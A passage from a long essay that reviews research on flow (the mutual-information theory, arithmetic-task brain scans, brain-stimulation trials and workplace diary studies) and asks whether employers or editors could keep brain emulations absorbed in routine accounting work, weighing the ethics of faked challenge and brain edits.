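Balance might matter because a well-matched task keeps the outcome open until the person acts. Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, turned this kind of idea into mathematics. They propose that flow increases with the mutual information between a person's means and her end. The means, M, is a state she brings about, such as hitting a bullseye. The end, E, is the outcome she is pursuing, such as winning a prize. Mutual information, I(M;E), measures how much seeing M reduces her uncertainty about E:

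I(M;E) = Σ p(m,e) × log₂ [ p(m,e) / ( p(m) × p(e) ) ]

The sum covers every combination of means and end. For each one, p(m,e) is the probability she gives to the combination, while p(m) and p(e) are the probabilities she gives to its parts separately. If hitting the bullseye has nothing to do with winning, p(m,e) equals p(m) × p(e), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

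Suppose that a hit always wins the prize, a miss never does, and she hits half the time. Two combinations are possible, a hit with a prize and a miss without one, and each has a probability of 0.5. Each contributes 0.5 × log₂ [0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5)], which is 0.5, so I(M;E) is 1 bit. If she always hits, the only possible combination is a hit with a prize, and I(M;E) is log₂ [1 / (1 × 1)], which is 0. She learns nothing about the prize from seeing the dart land, because she already knows that she will win.

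The link between means and end can also be loose. Suppose she hits half the time, and wins after 90 per cent of hits and 10 per cent of misses. Before she throws, her uncertainty about the prize is 1 bit. Once she has seen where the dart landed, it is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. Seeing the result removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so on this theory the looser game should absorb her less.

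### Five experiments

Melnikoff and colleagues tested the theory mainly with what they call the tile game. A grey tile appears on a screen, and the player tries to press the spacebar before it disappears. If she succeeds, the tile changes colour. She can win a ten-cent jackpot after either a hit or a miss, and she knows the odds for each. At the end she rates how immersive, engaging, engrossing and addictive the game was, how much control she felt, and whether the difficulty was right.

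The first two experiments had 365 and 249 participants. Each participant played two versions of a game, fifty trials each, with different odds. The chance of a hit ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, and the chance of a jackpot after a hit from 60 to 100 per cent. Flow rose with I(M;E) over the whole range. Balance can't explain this, because I(M;E) was unrelated to people's ratings of balance in the first experiment and negatively related to them in the second. Money can't explain it either, because games with higher I(M;E) didn't pay more on average. In the second experiment, people also pressed the spacebar faster and more consistently when I(M;E) was higher, which suggests they were more attentive.

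But higher I(M;E) also came with a stronger feeling of control and a bigger difference in winnings between a hit and a miss, and either might have caused the flow. The third experiment, with about 240 participants, separated these explanations. Everyone hit half the tiles, and every hit won the jackpot. In the "neutral" game a miss cost nothing, in the "punish" game it cost two cents, and in the "mixture" game chance decided whether it cost two cents or nothing. The mixture game therefore had three outcomes and an I(M;E) of 1.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for each of the others. People found it the most absorbing of the three, although it paid an average of 4.5 cents a trial, less than the neutral game's 5.

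In the fourth experiment, 941 people either played the tile game or watched it. Players' flow rose with the amount of information the tile gave about the jackpot, but watchers' flow didn't, even though the tile was just as informative for them. A coding error had lost the players' programmed odds, so Melnikoff and colleagues used each player's actual results instead. In the earlier experiments, the programmed odds and actual results had matched almost perfectly.

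In the fifth experiment, 397 people played fifty rounds of each of two hand games against a computer that chose at random. Rock, Paper, Scissors has three equally likely outcomes, so I(M;E) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In Odds vs. Evens, two players each show one or two fingers, and one of them wins if the sum is odd. It has two equally likely outcomes, so I(M;E) is 1 bit. Rock, Paper, Scissors produced more flow and more enjoyment, although skill could not help in either game.

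The results for enjoyment were less consistent than those for flow. In the second experiment, enjoyment ratings did not rise significantly with I(M;E), though people tended to choose the game with the higher value when asked which they would rather play again. In the third, participants enjoyed the mixture game more than the punish game but not significantly more than the neutral one. Melnikoff and colleagues also reran their analyses with different rules for excluding participants and processing the data, and the enjoyment results depended more on those choices than the flow results did.

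The experiments' questions about flow measure only absorption, one of the three parts of flow in the short definition. They don't cover whether control felt effortless or whether the game was worth playing for its own sake. The experiments are good evidence that uncertainty of the right kind makes a task absorbing, but weaker evidence that it makes a task rewarding, which is what a worker would want from permanent flow.

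The theory is also flexible about what counts as the means. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a player controls only her own hand, and against a random opponent she has a one in three chance of winning whatever she shows. If her own choice is the means, I(M;E) is therefore zero in both hand games. Melnikoff and colleagues get 1.58 bits by counting the opponent's hand as part of the means. They acknowledge that M and E depend on how the person sees the task, and that this makes the theory hard to apply where several descriptions are reasonable. An accountant's job, for example, can reasonably be described in many ways.

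The theory is also in some tension with the exam study. In the basic tile game, failing 80 per cent of the time gives the same I(M;E) as succeeding 80 per cent of the time, so the theory predicts equal flow. But the statistics students reported much less flow when the problem was too hard than when it was slightly too easy. Fear may account for this, since missing a tile has almost no consequences, while failing an exam can end a degree. Melnikoff and colleagues don't claim that I(M;E) is the only cause of flow, and the exam results suggest that it might not be the main one at work.

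### Too good to fail

If the theory is roughly right, making an emulation better at her job could take away her flow. Suppose the accountant's only goal is to find the missing money, and she learns whether she has succeeded by checking the totals. When she succeeds half the time, I(M;E) is 1 bit. It falls to 0.72 bits when she succeeds 80 per cent of the time, 0.29 at 95 per cent and 0.08 at 99 per cent. An employer who picks the best accountant out of a thousand will probably get one whose I(M;E) is near the bottom of that range. If an editor then makes her infallible, I(M;E) falls to zero.

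The accountant can regain flow without getting more accounts wrong if she has a second goal. If she always finds the error but also wants to find it within ten minutes, and manages this half the time, I(M;E) is back to 1 bit. If she cares which of four equally likely finishing times she achieves, it is 2 bits, twice the maximum from success and failure alone. Experts in easy jobs often set themselves similar goals, such as beating the clock or finding a more elegant solution.

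This only works if she wants to beat the clock. E is an end that the person desires, and showing her a stopwatch doesn't create that desire. This is similar to Barthelmäs and Keller's point about valuing the activity. Task matching can make the outcome uncertain, but it can't make her care about it, though an edit to her brain perhaps could.

The probabilities in the formula are also subjective. If an accountant never makes mistakes but thinks she succeeds half the time, the formula still gives her 1 bit. Her employer could therefore get error-free accounts while she stayed absorbed in the work, as long as she never learned her true success rate.

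### Counterfeit challenge

The players of the tile game were in a similar position. They thought they were testing their reactions, but the experimenters had decided in advance which tiles they would hit. On some trials the tile disappeared after 250 milliseconds, which is too fast for almost anyone, and on others it stayed for 750, which is easy. Players felt they had been slightly too slow on some trials and just in time on others. The game absorbed them even though the challenge was fake. They did have to press the spacebar, but pressing it faster would hardly ever have made a difference.

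False information about a task may have a similar effect. In *Disentangling the effects of task difficulty and effort on flow experience*, Lu, Van der Linden and Bakker (2025) showed 37 students pairs of grids made of 4, 64 or 196 black and grey squares and asked whether the two grids were identical. Before some blocks the experimenters truthfully said that half the pairs would differ, and before others they falsely said 80 per cent. On challenging grids, the students searched for longer and reported more flow when they expected more differences. Lu and colleagues treat the longer search as a sign of effort and suggest that effort, as well as difficulty, contributes to flow. But someone who expects a difference will keep looking before she answers "identical", so search time is an imperfect measure of effort. In addition, a brain response that earlier studies had linked to flow did not follow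 the same pattern as the flow ratings.

An employer could fake challenge for an emulated accountant in several ways. He could plant errors in the ledger for her to find, or hide from her that she always finds the real ones. An editor could even fix her estimate of her own chances at 50 per cent, whatever her record. Resets would help keep up any of these deceptions. A human player who misses half the tiles for a month may notice that trying harder makes no difference, but an emulation who is reset every morning has only one day to notice it.

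If welfare consists only of how a life feels, it is hard to see what the accountant loses directly. The suspense feels the same to her whether or not she could really have failed. Fake challenge might even be better for her than real challenge, since an employer can limit how often she fails and prevent terrible consequences.

Even on this view, she may lose something indirectly. Melnikoff and colleagues speculate that people become absorbed when I(M;E) is high because such situations offer a lot to learn about which actions lead to which results. In the tile game there was almost nothing to learn, because the timing of the tiles decided the result. A worker in a game like that could practise for years without getting better at anything. If she also believes she fails half the time, she may ask for help she doesn't need, or accept a low wage because she underestimates her worth.

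Adding small random fines to the mixture game made it more absorbing, although it paid less and people did not enjoy it significantly more. An employer who cared only about absorption might therefore decide to dock workers' pay at random. Melnikoff and colleagues point out that slot machines have very high I(M;E), but few people would consider them a model for a good job.

People who think that achievement matters in itself have a stronger objection. When the accountant finds an error that her employer planted, she has used her skill, but she is wrong to think she has corrected the accounts. When she finds a real error after false suspense, she has done what she thinks she has, and is mistaken only about how likely she was to fail. The second deception seems much less serious. The tile game involves hardly any achievement, since anyone who pressed the spacebar at a normal speed would have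 got the same results.

None of these objections applies to challenges that are openly artificial. A golfer knows that she could carry the ball to the hole, and a crossword solver knows that someone has hidden the answers on purpose. They accept the obstacle because they want the activity it makes possible. The accountant's race against the clock is like this if she agrees to it and the clock is accurate. The hand games give some reason to think that deception is unnecessary, since most adults know that Rock, Paper, Scissors against a computer is largely luck, and the participants still found it more absorbing than the other game. An employer has little excuse for deceiving his workers if openly artificial games would also keep them absorbed.

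### From fifty tiles to a working life

All of this evidence on I(M;E) comes from games that people played for fifty rounds. Short experiments are good at showing causes, because the experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest constant, but the differences they measure are small. From pilot data, Melnikoff and colleagues expected a correlation of about 0.2 between I(M;E) and flow, which would account for about 4 per cent of the variation in flow. Someone who finds one tile game more engrossing than another may still be far from the state the climbers described. Durcan and colleagues' doubts about brief, unfamiliar tasks that participants didn't choose apply to the tile game as much as to Tetris.

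Real work is also more complicated. The accountant wants to find today's error, close the books by Friday, impress her manager and keep her job, and each correction gives her a different amount of information about each goal. Melnikoff and colleagues accept that nobody could calculate I(M;E) exactly for tasks like this, and suggest that the brain uses a quick approximation. Until researchers know that approximation, an employer can't simply adjust her work so that I(M;E) equals 1 bit.

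Most studies of real settings find that challenge matters, but they are worse at isolating its effect. In *Flow Experience and Innovative Behavior of University Teachers* (2025), teachers whose challenges matched their skills reported more flow at work. So did those with clear goals, quick feedback and an interest in the work for its own sake. Teachers who saw more risk in their work reported less flow. The negative effect of risk fits the exam study better than it fits a theory based on uncertainty alone. Tools that make work easier may also reduce absorption. According to *Understanding EFL learners' excessive use of translation software*, Kruk and Kałużna (2025) reported that language learners often became less engaged when they used AI or machine translation, because they felt it made the task far too easy.

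Rosas and colleagues followed 56 schoolchildren through nine one-hour lessons in robotics or design, much longer than most flow experiments. The children wore heart-rate bands. In two of the four groups, the teacher saw a traffic light that estimated the group's flow from its average heart rate and suggested adjustments. Rosas and colleagues interpret the results as preliminary support for the balance claim. But the groups with the traffic light came a year after the others, one of the researchers taught all four groups, and heart rate responds to many things besides flow. The study is better evidence that a teacher can run such a system in an ordinary classroom than that balance absorbed the children.

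The shortness of the laboratory games is less of a problem for some emulations than it would be for human employees. An hour-long spur lives little longer than some of these experiments lasted, so any effect that takes weeks to wear off will not have time to do so. But unlike a novice at an unfamiliar game, the spur remembers years of accounting before the copy, including how often she found the money. If she remembers always finding it, the hour will hold very little suspense for her.

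## Brain activity in flow and what an editor could change

An editor could try to make that hour absorbing without changing the work, by giving the spur the brain activity that normally goes with flow. The editor would need to know which activity produces flow and which only accompanies it. Neuroscientists can describe fairly well what happens in the brain when the difficulty of mental arithmetic matches a person's skill, but they know much less about which of that activity causes flow.

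### Sums in a scanner

Much of the evidence comes from one experiment, which Martin Ulrich's group at the University of Ulm has run several times. A volunteer lies in an MRI scanner, which measures blood flow or blood oxygen as a sign of activity in each part of the brain. He adds numbers in his head and has ten seconds to enter each answer. In the easy blocks, he gets sums like 102 + 5. In the matched blocks, the computer makes the next sum harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. In the hard blocks, the sums start well above his ability and stay there.

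The Ulm researchers call these conditions boredom (easy sums), flow (matched sums) and overload (hard sums). They look for brain regions that are either more active or less active during the matched sums than during both other kinds. The hard sums matter because comparing the matched sums only with easy ones would pick up everything that changes when a person makes an effort.

Katahira, Yamazaki and colleagues (2018), in *EEG Correlates of the Flow State*, gave 16 students almost the same task and recorded their brains' electrical activity from the scalp. The students got 99.7 per cent of the easy sums right, 54.4 per cent of the matched sums and 16.9 per cent of the hard ones. They reported the most flow during the matched sums, although they got nearly half of them wrong and weren't told which, so even ordinary flow doesn't guarantee good work.

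Barnett and Vasiu (2026), in *Enhanced functional connectivity between the default mode network and executive control network*, review nine imaging studies, four of them from Ulm. In the earliest, from 2014, the medial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala were less active in 27 students during the matched sums. The medial prefrontal cortex lies behind the middle of the forehead and is active when people think about themselves. The amygdala responds to threats and other arousing things. A frontal region that helps control attention was more active, as was the putamen, which contributes to reward and practised movement. The Ulm group repeated the experiment with 41 men in 2022 and again found less activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and amygdala, and more in regions for attention and control.

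This fits how people describe flow. Someone who is not thinking about himself should have a less active medial prefrontal cortex, and someone who is not worried should have a less active amygdala. But the men's skin conductance, which rises with sweating, was highest during the matched sums, so their bodies were not especially calm.

The evidence about reward is less consistent. Blank, Klucharev and Shestakova (2026), in *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies*, describe an experiment in which the putamen and a region involved in control were more active, and more closely connected, when a game was neither too hard nor too easy. They suggest that reward and control work together in flow. Barnett and Vasiu are more cautious about this experiment because its players also had to do a reaction-time task, which might explain the activity. In the 41 men from Ulm, the ventral striatum, a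 core region for processing rewards like food and money, was less active during the matched sums than during the others.

Nine studies is a small number, and two of them examined creative thinking without measuring flow. Two of the other seven analysed the same 41 men. The Ulm group scanned only men in all four of its studies, at first to avoid hormonal changes over the menstrual cycle. The review's title refers to stronger connections in flow between the control regions and the default mode network, a set of regions active in mind-wandering and in thinking about oneself, other people, the past and the future, but the direct evidence for them comes from the two studies of creative thinking. Barnett and Vasiu also warn that quieter default mode regions might cause flow, result from it, or share a cause with it.

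### What quietens the medial prefrontal cortex?

Ulrich, Keller and Grön (2016), in *Dorsal Raphe Nucleus Down-Regulates Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Experience of Flow*, suspected that the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of brainstem cells that sends serotonin to much of the brain, reduces activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during flow. They reanalysed earlier scans of 23 men by fitting 64 mathematical models of how the raphe, the medial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala might influence one another. No model was clearly best, so they averaged over the most successful family.

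In the averaged model, the raphe damped the medial prefrontal cortex most during the matched sums. Men who showed this pattern more strongly also reported more flow, with a correlation of 0.60.

| | Easy sums | Matched sums | Hard sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (Katahira and colleagues) | 99.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% |
| Activity in medial prefrontal cortex and amygdala (Ulm scans) | Higher | Lower | Higher |
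| Activity in anterior insula (Ulm scans) | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Damping by the raphe, in Hz (Ulrich and colleagues) | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The damping was significantly stronger for matched sums than for easy ones, but not significantly stronger than for hard ones. The raphe may therefore damp self-monitoring during any demanding task, including one that overwhelms people. Its effect on the amygdala did not depend on the difficulty. The word "down-regulates" in the title is also too strong for the method, since nobody altered the raphe to see what would happen, and the scans did not measure serotonin.

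*Role of the right anterior insula for the emergence of flow* (Ulrich, Niemann and Grön, 2022) tested another candidate in the 41 men. Some neuroscientists think the right anterior insula switches the brain from the default mode network to its control regions when something important needs attention. If it did this during flow, its activity should have become less closely tied to activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. The researchers found no such change, even with a more lenient statistical threshold.

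The insula did become more closely connected to control regions in the upper, outer part of the frontal lobes. But activity in those regions rose steadily from easy to hard sums, so it seemed to follow difficulty rather than flow. Ulrich and colleagues concluded that the insula probably has no substantial role in organising the brain activity of flow. Forty-one people are too few to rule out a weak effect, but an editor would have little reason to start with the insula.

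### Other hypotheses

The psychologist Arne Dietrich proposed that the frontal lobes as a whole become less active in flow, which lets practised skills run without interference. This is probably wrong as a general account. *Peripheral-physiological and neural correlates of the flow experience while playing video games* describes two Tetris studies that failed to confirm it, and some frontal regions became more active in the Ulm scans. It may still be true of experts, perhaps because only someone who has mastered a skill can perform it well without supervising each movement. Barnett and Vasiu describe a study of 32 jazz guitarists in which experienced players had less frontal activity when they rated their flow as high.

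Dopamine may help explain why some people enter flow more easily than others. De Manzano and colleagues (2013), whom Ulrich and colleagues cite, found that proneness to flow correlated with the availability of one type of dopamine receptor in the dorsal striatum. This makes the receptors a natural target for an edit meant to increase proneness to flow. But a correlation across people does not show that adding receptors would make anyone more prone to flow, and none of the studies in Barnett and Vasiu's review measured dopamine directly.

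Another hypothesis is that bursts of activity in the locus coeruleus, a brainstem nucleus that releases noradrenaline, reset attention and pull people away from what they are doing. In *Transcutaneous vagus nerve stimulation (tVNS) modulates flow experience* (2018), researchers proposed this to explain why participants reported less absorption in a half-hour task when their vagus nerve was stimulated through the skin than under sham stimulation. Wienke, Grueschow and colleagues (2023), in *Phasic, Event-Related Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation*, point out that earlier studies found no consistent effect of stimulating this nerve at the ear on signs of locus coeruleus activity. If the explanation is nevertheless right, an editor could deepen an emulation's absorption by suppressing the bursts, but the emulation would then be hard to distract, even with a fire alarm.

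### Attempts to induce flow

To find out what causes flow, researchers have to change the brain and see whether flow changes too. One method is to pass a weak direct current between two electrodes on the scalp. This makes brain cells near the positive electrode easier to excite and those near the negative electrode harder to excite.

Gold and Ciorciari (2019), in *A Transcranial Stimulation Intervention to Support Flow State Induction*, tried this on people playing video games. Following Dietrich's hypothesis, they put the negative electrode over the left side of the frontal lobes. They put the positive electrode over the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the head. Real stimulation lasted twenty minutes and sham stimulation thirty seconds, which was long enough to cause the same itch. Participants who received the sham believed it was real.

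In the first experiment, 11 men who regularly played shooting games received both real and sham stimulation, a week apart. Their average flow score rose by 0.37 after real stimulation and by 0.08 after sham. In the second, 21 people who rarely played video games were randomly assigned to real or sham stimulation and played Tetris. When the game adapted to their skill, flow rose by 0.27 after real stimulation and fell by 0.13 after sham. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) were 0.10 and 0.13, so stimulation accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in flow scores not explained by other factors in the analysis.

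Both experiments were very small, and their statistics overstate the strength of the evidence. A comparison of two treatments in 11 men would normally leave ten degrees of freedom for error, a measure of how much independent information the data contain. The analysis used 54, so it probably treated repeated rounds by the same man as rounds by different men. The Tetris players also completed 3.5 more lines after real stimulation, compared with 0.3 more after sham. The current may have increased their flow only by helping them play better.

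Gold and Ciorciari knew of only one earlier published study that had used direct current to influence flow, by Ulrich's group in 2018. That group placed the positive electrode over the middle of the forehead, and the stimulation increased flow in people who had been experiencing little of it. Because the two teams stimulated different places, their results do not replicate each other.

The stimulation results also fit badly with the scans. The medial prefrontal cortex is less active in flow, yet Ulrich's group increased flow with a current that should have made it more excitable. Gold and Ciorciari increased flow with a current that should have made one of the outer frontal regions less excitable, although the scans mostly showed more activity in those regions during flow. Only the current at their parietal electrode should have changed excitability in the direction the scans suggest. These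 results don't flatly contradict the scans, because currents through the scalp are imprecise and Gold and Ciorciari measured flow after the current had stopped. But an editor who copied the pattern from the scans into an emulation could not count on getting flow.

Researchers could settle this with emulations by giving two copies of the accountant the same ledger, damping the medial prefrontal cortex in one, and comparing how absorbed the copies became, how much they enjoyed the work and how many errors they found. Human experiments can't match this because no electrode could damp the region as precisely and no two volunteers are as similar as two copies.

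### Seligman's lizard

Seligman is doubtful about an "interesting pharmacology of flow" because he thinks flow has no shortcuts. He supported this with a story about a starving South American lizard kept by Julian Jaynes, one of his teachers at Princeton. The lizard refused flies, fruit and Chinese takeaway. One day Jaynes put a section of the *New York Times* over his ham sandwich, and the lizard stalked across the room, leapt onto the table, shredded the newspaper and ate the sandwich. Seligman concludes that people have to use their highest strengths before they can be in flow, just as the lizard had to hunt before it could eat.

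The stimulation experiments do not refute him, even if their results hold up. The participants were all playing a game that demanded skill, so the current at most helped them get more flow out of a real activity. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that a proneness edit could work and no evidence that a state lock could.

Ulrich and colleagues suggest testing their raphe hypothesis with drugs that strengthen or weaken the effects of serotonin, which they expect to intensify or interrupt flow. If that worked, there would be a pharmacology of flow, though perhaps not one that Seligman would find interesting. Many people already take antidepressants that act on serotonin. These drugs can reduce brooding, but they are not known to make patients deeply and happily absorbed in routine tasks like paperwork.

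Part of the argument fails for emulations. The lizard refused to eat before hunting because of how its brain worked, which an editor could in principle change. The edited lizard would eat the sandwich straight away, but it still would not have hunted anything. An edit might likewise let someone feel flow without using her abilities, which Seligman thinks flow requires.

### Raising positive feeling

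The most obvious edit is to make work more pleasant. An editor could strengthen the small satisfaction the accountant gets from each correct match, or raise her mood no matter what she is doing.

If the extra pleasure depends on correct matches, she has a reason to keep matching carefully, but she might not become absorbed. The ventral striatum was less active during the matched sums, so an editor who turned up its activity could be moving her brain away from flow. Ulrich and colleagues speculate that enjoying an activity for its own sake may even require the system for outside rewards to be relatively inactive. An accountant who wanted rewards more strongly might keep looking at her running total instead of the invoices.

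A constant good mood would feel rewarding however well or badly she did her work. The ventral striatum responds both to the rewards people expect and to those they get, and the difference between the two helps them learn. If posting an invoice to the wrong account feels as good as posting it to the right one, she has lost one of the signals that would teach her to avoid the mistake. She also might not be absorbed in her work, since people can be cheerful while paying very little attention, as the German employees were while watching television.

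### Suppressing self-monitoring

An editor could instead reduce activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, directly or through the raphe. The accountant might then stop worrying about what her manager thinks of her and give the ledger her full attention. This could help a great deal if self-consciousness is what usually keeps her out of flow.

Suppressing the default mode network could also produce absorption without reward. In the raphe study, the network's activity fell almost as much when the sums overwhelmed people as when the sums suited them. An overworked accountant can be too busy to think about herself and still have a horrible afternoon. Because people also use the network to reflect on their own emotions, suppressing it could make an emulation unhappy and less able to notice or object to its unhappiness. Asking the emulation how it felt might therefore not reveal the problem.

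Her work might suffer too. The network also helps people remember past events, imagine future ones, follow stories, judge right and wrong, and work out what others think and feel. Matching invoices needs little of this, but finding a missing sum may need a lot. If she suspects that a tired clerk typed 91 instead of 19, she is imagining what the clerk was thinking. In the studies of creative thinking that Barnett and Vasiu review, people with stronger connections between default mode and control regions tended to have more original ideas. The edit could make her better at the dull work of matching invoices but worse at finding missing sums, which used to absorb her.

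### Are meditators less human?

The blogger Scott Alexander fears that competition will produce emulations who are "neurologically incapable of having their minds drift off while on the job". In *How Human Are Meditators?*, Hanson suggests that employers might achieve this by cutting back the default mode network. He thinks human brains became so large partly because our ancestors had to track how others saw them and prepare defences against accusations. An emulation who could do her job without this tracking and preparation might spend much less time brooding about her image.

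Hanson then notes that meditators try to reduce the influence of the same network. He quotes the writer Sam Harris, who reports that meditation lowers its activity, especially in experienced meditators, who also find unpleasant sensations less unpleasant. Harris considers freedom from the illusion of the self the deepest goal of spirituality. Hanson asks whether emulations with a reduced network would be achieving our highest spiritual ideals or would be "empty shells mostly devoid of human value", since he thinks they can't be both.

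But meditating and cutting out the network are different changes. A meditator's network is less active for a while but still works, so afterwards she can remember her mother's birthday, feel guilty about forgetting it last year and plan what to buy. An emulation whose network has been cut out may be unable to do any of these things, though the two might look similar in a scanner while they concentrate.

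Low activity in the network is also a poor sign of spiritual progress, because activity falls during ordinary laboratory tests of attention too, and nobody thinks those lead to enlightenment. Meditation and flow also differ in what people notice. Harris describes being "freely and nonjudgmentally aware" of the present, so a meditator should notice a headache, whereas Csikszentmihalyi's chess players noticed theirs only after the game.

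The hard case is an editor who leaves the network intact but permanently suppresses its activity, as a state lock might. The accountant still has all her memories of her mother, but she never thinks of her again. This is much closer to the loss that Alexander fears than to meditation, because the meditator's quiet mind is harmless as long as she can leave it. For a spur who exists for an hour, the difference is smaller, since an hour of hard concentration would suppress most of the same thoughts.

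Hanson's optimistic answer would be more plausible if an editor could remove only the brooding. The accountant would stop rehearsing excuses for her manager but would still care about her friends, remember her childhood and know when she was miserable. That might be what many meditators want. But thinking about oneself, thinking about other people and remembering the past all involve the same network, and nobody yet knows how to suppress one without damaging the others.

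### Altering the sense of challenge and control

An editor could also change how hard the work seems, or how well the accountant thinks she is doing, but it is hard to say where in the brain he would do it. Blank and colleagues describe a study that looked for brain activity linked to each component of flow during a video game. A balance between challenge and ability correlated with activity in the striatum, cerebellum, thalamus, and parietal and movement areas. The feeling of control correlated with activity in visual, movement, cerebellar and thalamic regions. Katahira and colleagues add that the players' hand movements may have caused some of the activity. No region stands out as the place where the brain represents being in control.

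If the editor increased only the sense of challenge, easy work might start to feel threatening. The accountant would pay close attention, as people do when they are afraid of making a mistake, but she might hate it. Increasing only the sense of control could make people overconfident. In the hard blocks of the arithmetic task, people got about five sums in six wrong, and someone with enough artificial confidence might feel that those sums suited her perfectly and keep getting them wrong. Gold and Ciorciari's shooting-game players may be a mild example of flow increasing without ability. They reported more flow after stimulation but did not score significantly more kills, though 11 men are too few to show that their play stayed the same.

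The edit is easiest to defend when the person's sense of control is already wrong. Some competent people are convinced that they are about to fail, and the statistics students who felt unskilled had less flow. If the accountant finds nine errors in ten but expects to find only five, an editor could raise her expectation to match her record. She would have a more accurate view of herself and would probably worry less. But if the informational theory is right, the work would also absorb her less, because she would be less uncertain about the result.

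## Whether flow can last without variety

An edit that put the accountant into flow on Monday morning might not keep her there until Friday. Nobody has observed permanent flow. Psychologists have studied flow through people's memories of how long they were absorbed and through diaries that employees kept for a few weeks, and in both it comes and goes.

### How long flow lasts

Magyaródi and Oláh (2015), in *A Cross-Sectional Survey Study About the Most Common Solitary and Social Flow*, gave 1,709 Hungarian adults a description of flow and asked which activity most typically produced it and how many hours the experience lasted. People reported an average of 2.8 hours for things they did alone and 2.5 hours for things they did together. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the average. Among the most common solitary activities, flow lasted longer during work and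 study than during sport, reading or creative hobbies.

These figures are probably too high for unbroken flow. Someone who paints all afternoon may report the whole afternoon as flow, including the time she spent cleaning brushes. People in flow also misjudge time. Clapp, Karwowski and Hancock (2023), in *Simplicity and predictability*, interviewed an accounts payable clerk who would guess that half an hour had passed when it was almost an hour. *Measuring Dispositional Flow* describes flow as relatively short.

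Most people don't experience flow often. *Finding Flow* reports that about one in five Americans say that, several times a day, they get so involved in something that nothing else seems to matter. About 15 per cent say this never happens to them. Of 6,469 Germans who answered the same question, 23 per cent said "often", 40 per cent "sometimes" and 25 per cent "rarely". The rest said "never" or didn't know.

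More intense flow may also last longer. In *Inducing and disrupting flow during music performance*, musicians who reported more intense flow also spent a larger share of the performance in it, with a correlation of 0.56. The link came mainly from their sense of playing fluently, and absorption on its own was not significantly related to the share of time. With only 20 sets of ratings, this is at most weak evidence that fluency sustains flow better than deep concentration does.

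### Flow across working days

Lucía Ceja and José Navarro have used experience sampling to study how flow changes over days and weeks. In *Dynamics of flow*, Ceja and Navarro Cid (2009) studied 20 employees and found that flow followed a chaotic pattern in 80 per cent of them. A chaotic pattern follows rules, but tiny differences grow so fast that nobody can predict it far ahead. In *Dynamic patterns of flow in the workplace*, Ceja and Navarro Cid (2011) found chaos in 75 per cent of a new sample of 60 employees, who supplied 6,981 diary entries. High levels of flow were associated with chaos, so the people with the most flow did not have it steadily.

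However, the 60 employees made only about 116 entries each (6,981 in total), which is not many for telling chaos from noise. Their work also kept changing. A person who is absorbed at ten, in a meeting at eleven and on the phone at noon will have an irregular diary even if her brain could have stayed in flow all morning.

Ceja and Navarro Cid (2012), in *Suddenly I get into the zone*, fitted the same kind of data with a cusp catastrophe model, which allows for sudden jumps. In this model, flow rises smoothly with skill when challenge is low. When challenge is high, flow and its absence are both stable, and a slight change in skill can move a person from one to the other. The model fitted better than models without jumps, especially for high levels of flow.

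Reuteler-Maggio, Ceja and Navarro, in *A Closer Look at the Challenge-Skills Relationship*, analysed 3,640 entries that the same 60 employees made during work. They cite a meta-analysis in which, on average, 71.5 per cent of the variation in flow was between moments in the same person's life, compared with about 45 per cent for positive mood. Flow therefore seems less stable than positive mood.

Their own evidence for sudden jumps is weaker than it first looks. The cusp model outperformed a simple linear model only among the 13 employees who felt more skilled when they felt more challenged, where it explained 48 per cent of the variation in flow, compared with 35 per cent for the linear model. Among 20 others it explained less than the linear model, 26 per cent against 34, and among the remaining 27 both explained 8 per cent. The researchers also treated the entries as separate snapshots,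 so they inferred the jumps from the overall shape of the data and didn't observe anyone making one. If the jumps are real, a small change in the ledger could tip an emulation out of flow altogether, and an editor could not rely on gentle adjustments to keep her in it.

### What brings it to an end

Clapp and colleagues interviewed 17 people with repetitive office jobs, such as bookkeeping and data entry, and asked what usually ended their flow. Almost all the answers were distractions, unexpected changes in the work, or finishing a batch of work. Most of the workers got back into flow almost immediately after an interruption.

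An employer of emulations could prevent nearly all of this. The accountant's virtual office could leave out chatty colleagues and email alerts, and a scheduler could keep adding invoices to the pile. Fatigue and the need for sleep would still break her concentration, but the employer could remove both by restoring her to a rested state.

The effect of practice is harder to avoid. Suppose she finds half the discrepancies she looks for at first, 90 per cent after some months, and eventually 99 per cent. On the informational theory of flow, each search then resolves less uncertainty and should absorb her less, as the table shows.

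| Success rate | Information from a success | Information from a failure | Average per attempt, I(M;E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.08 bits |

The information from a single result is −log₂ of its probability, so a failure gives her more information the rarer it is. But failures become rare faster than they become informative. At a 99 per cent success rate, she would have to work through about twelve times as many discrepancies an hour to resolve as much uncertainty as she did as a beginner. The theory concerns single attempts, so it is unclear whether working faster would restore her absorption.

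Csikszentmihalyi concludes from this decline that somebody who wants to stay in flow has to keep getting better. In *Finding Flow* he says that a person whose challenges have become too low gets back into flow by increasing them, and one whose challenges are too great can return by learning new skills. A climber who has mastered one cliff, for example, looks for a steeper one. *Measuring Dispositional Flow* adds that people seek out the activities in which they have found flow, and become more expert by repeating them. If Csikszentmihalyi is right, an emulation who stayed in flow by ordinary means would also have a life of steady growth, which is a much better prospect than contentment in front of an empty page. A state lock would take away her reason to look for harder challenges.

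### People who stay absorbed in easy work

Not everyone needs increasingly difficult tasks to find flow. Several of the office workers told Clapp and colleagues that practice got them into flow. An analyst who manages access to her company's computer systems found the job challenging at first, but got into flow more easily once she knew every step. A man who assigns university classes to rooms said that new tasks were stressful until he had done them two or three times. A quality checker said that simpler tasks made it easier to "get into the zone". On average these people had been in their jobs for seven and a half years.

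One accounts payable clerk spends much of the day comparing lists of numbers, gets absorbed in them, and feels "catharsis" when they balance. This suggests that matching invoices need not bore an accountant.

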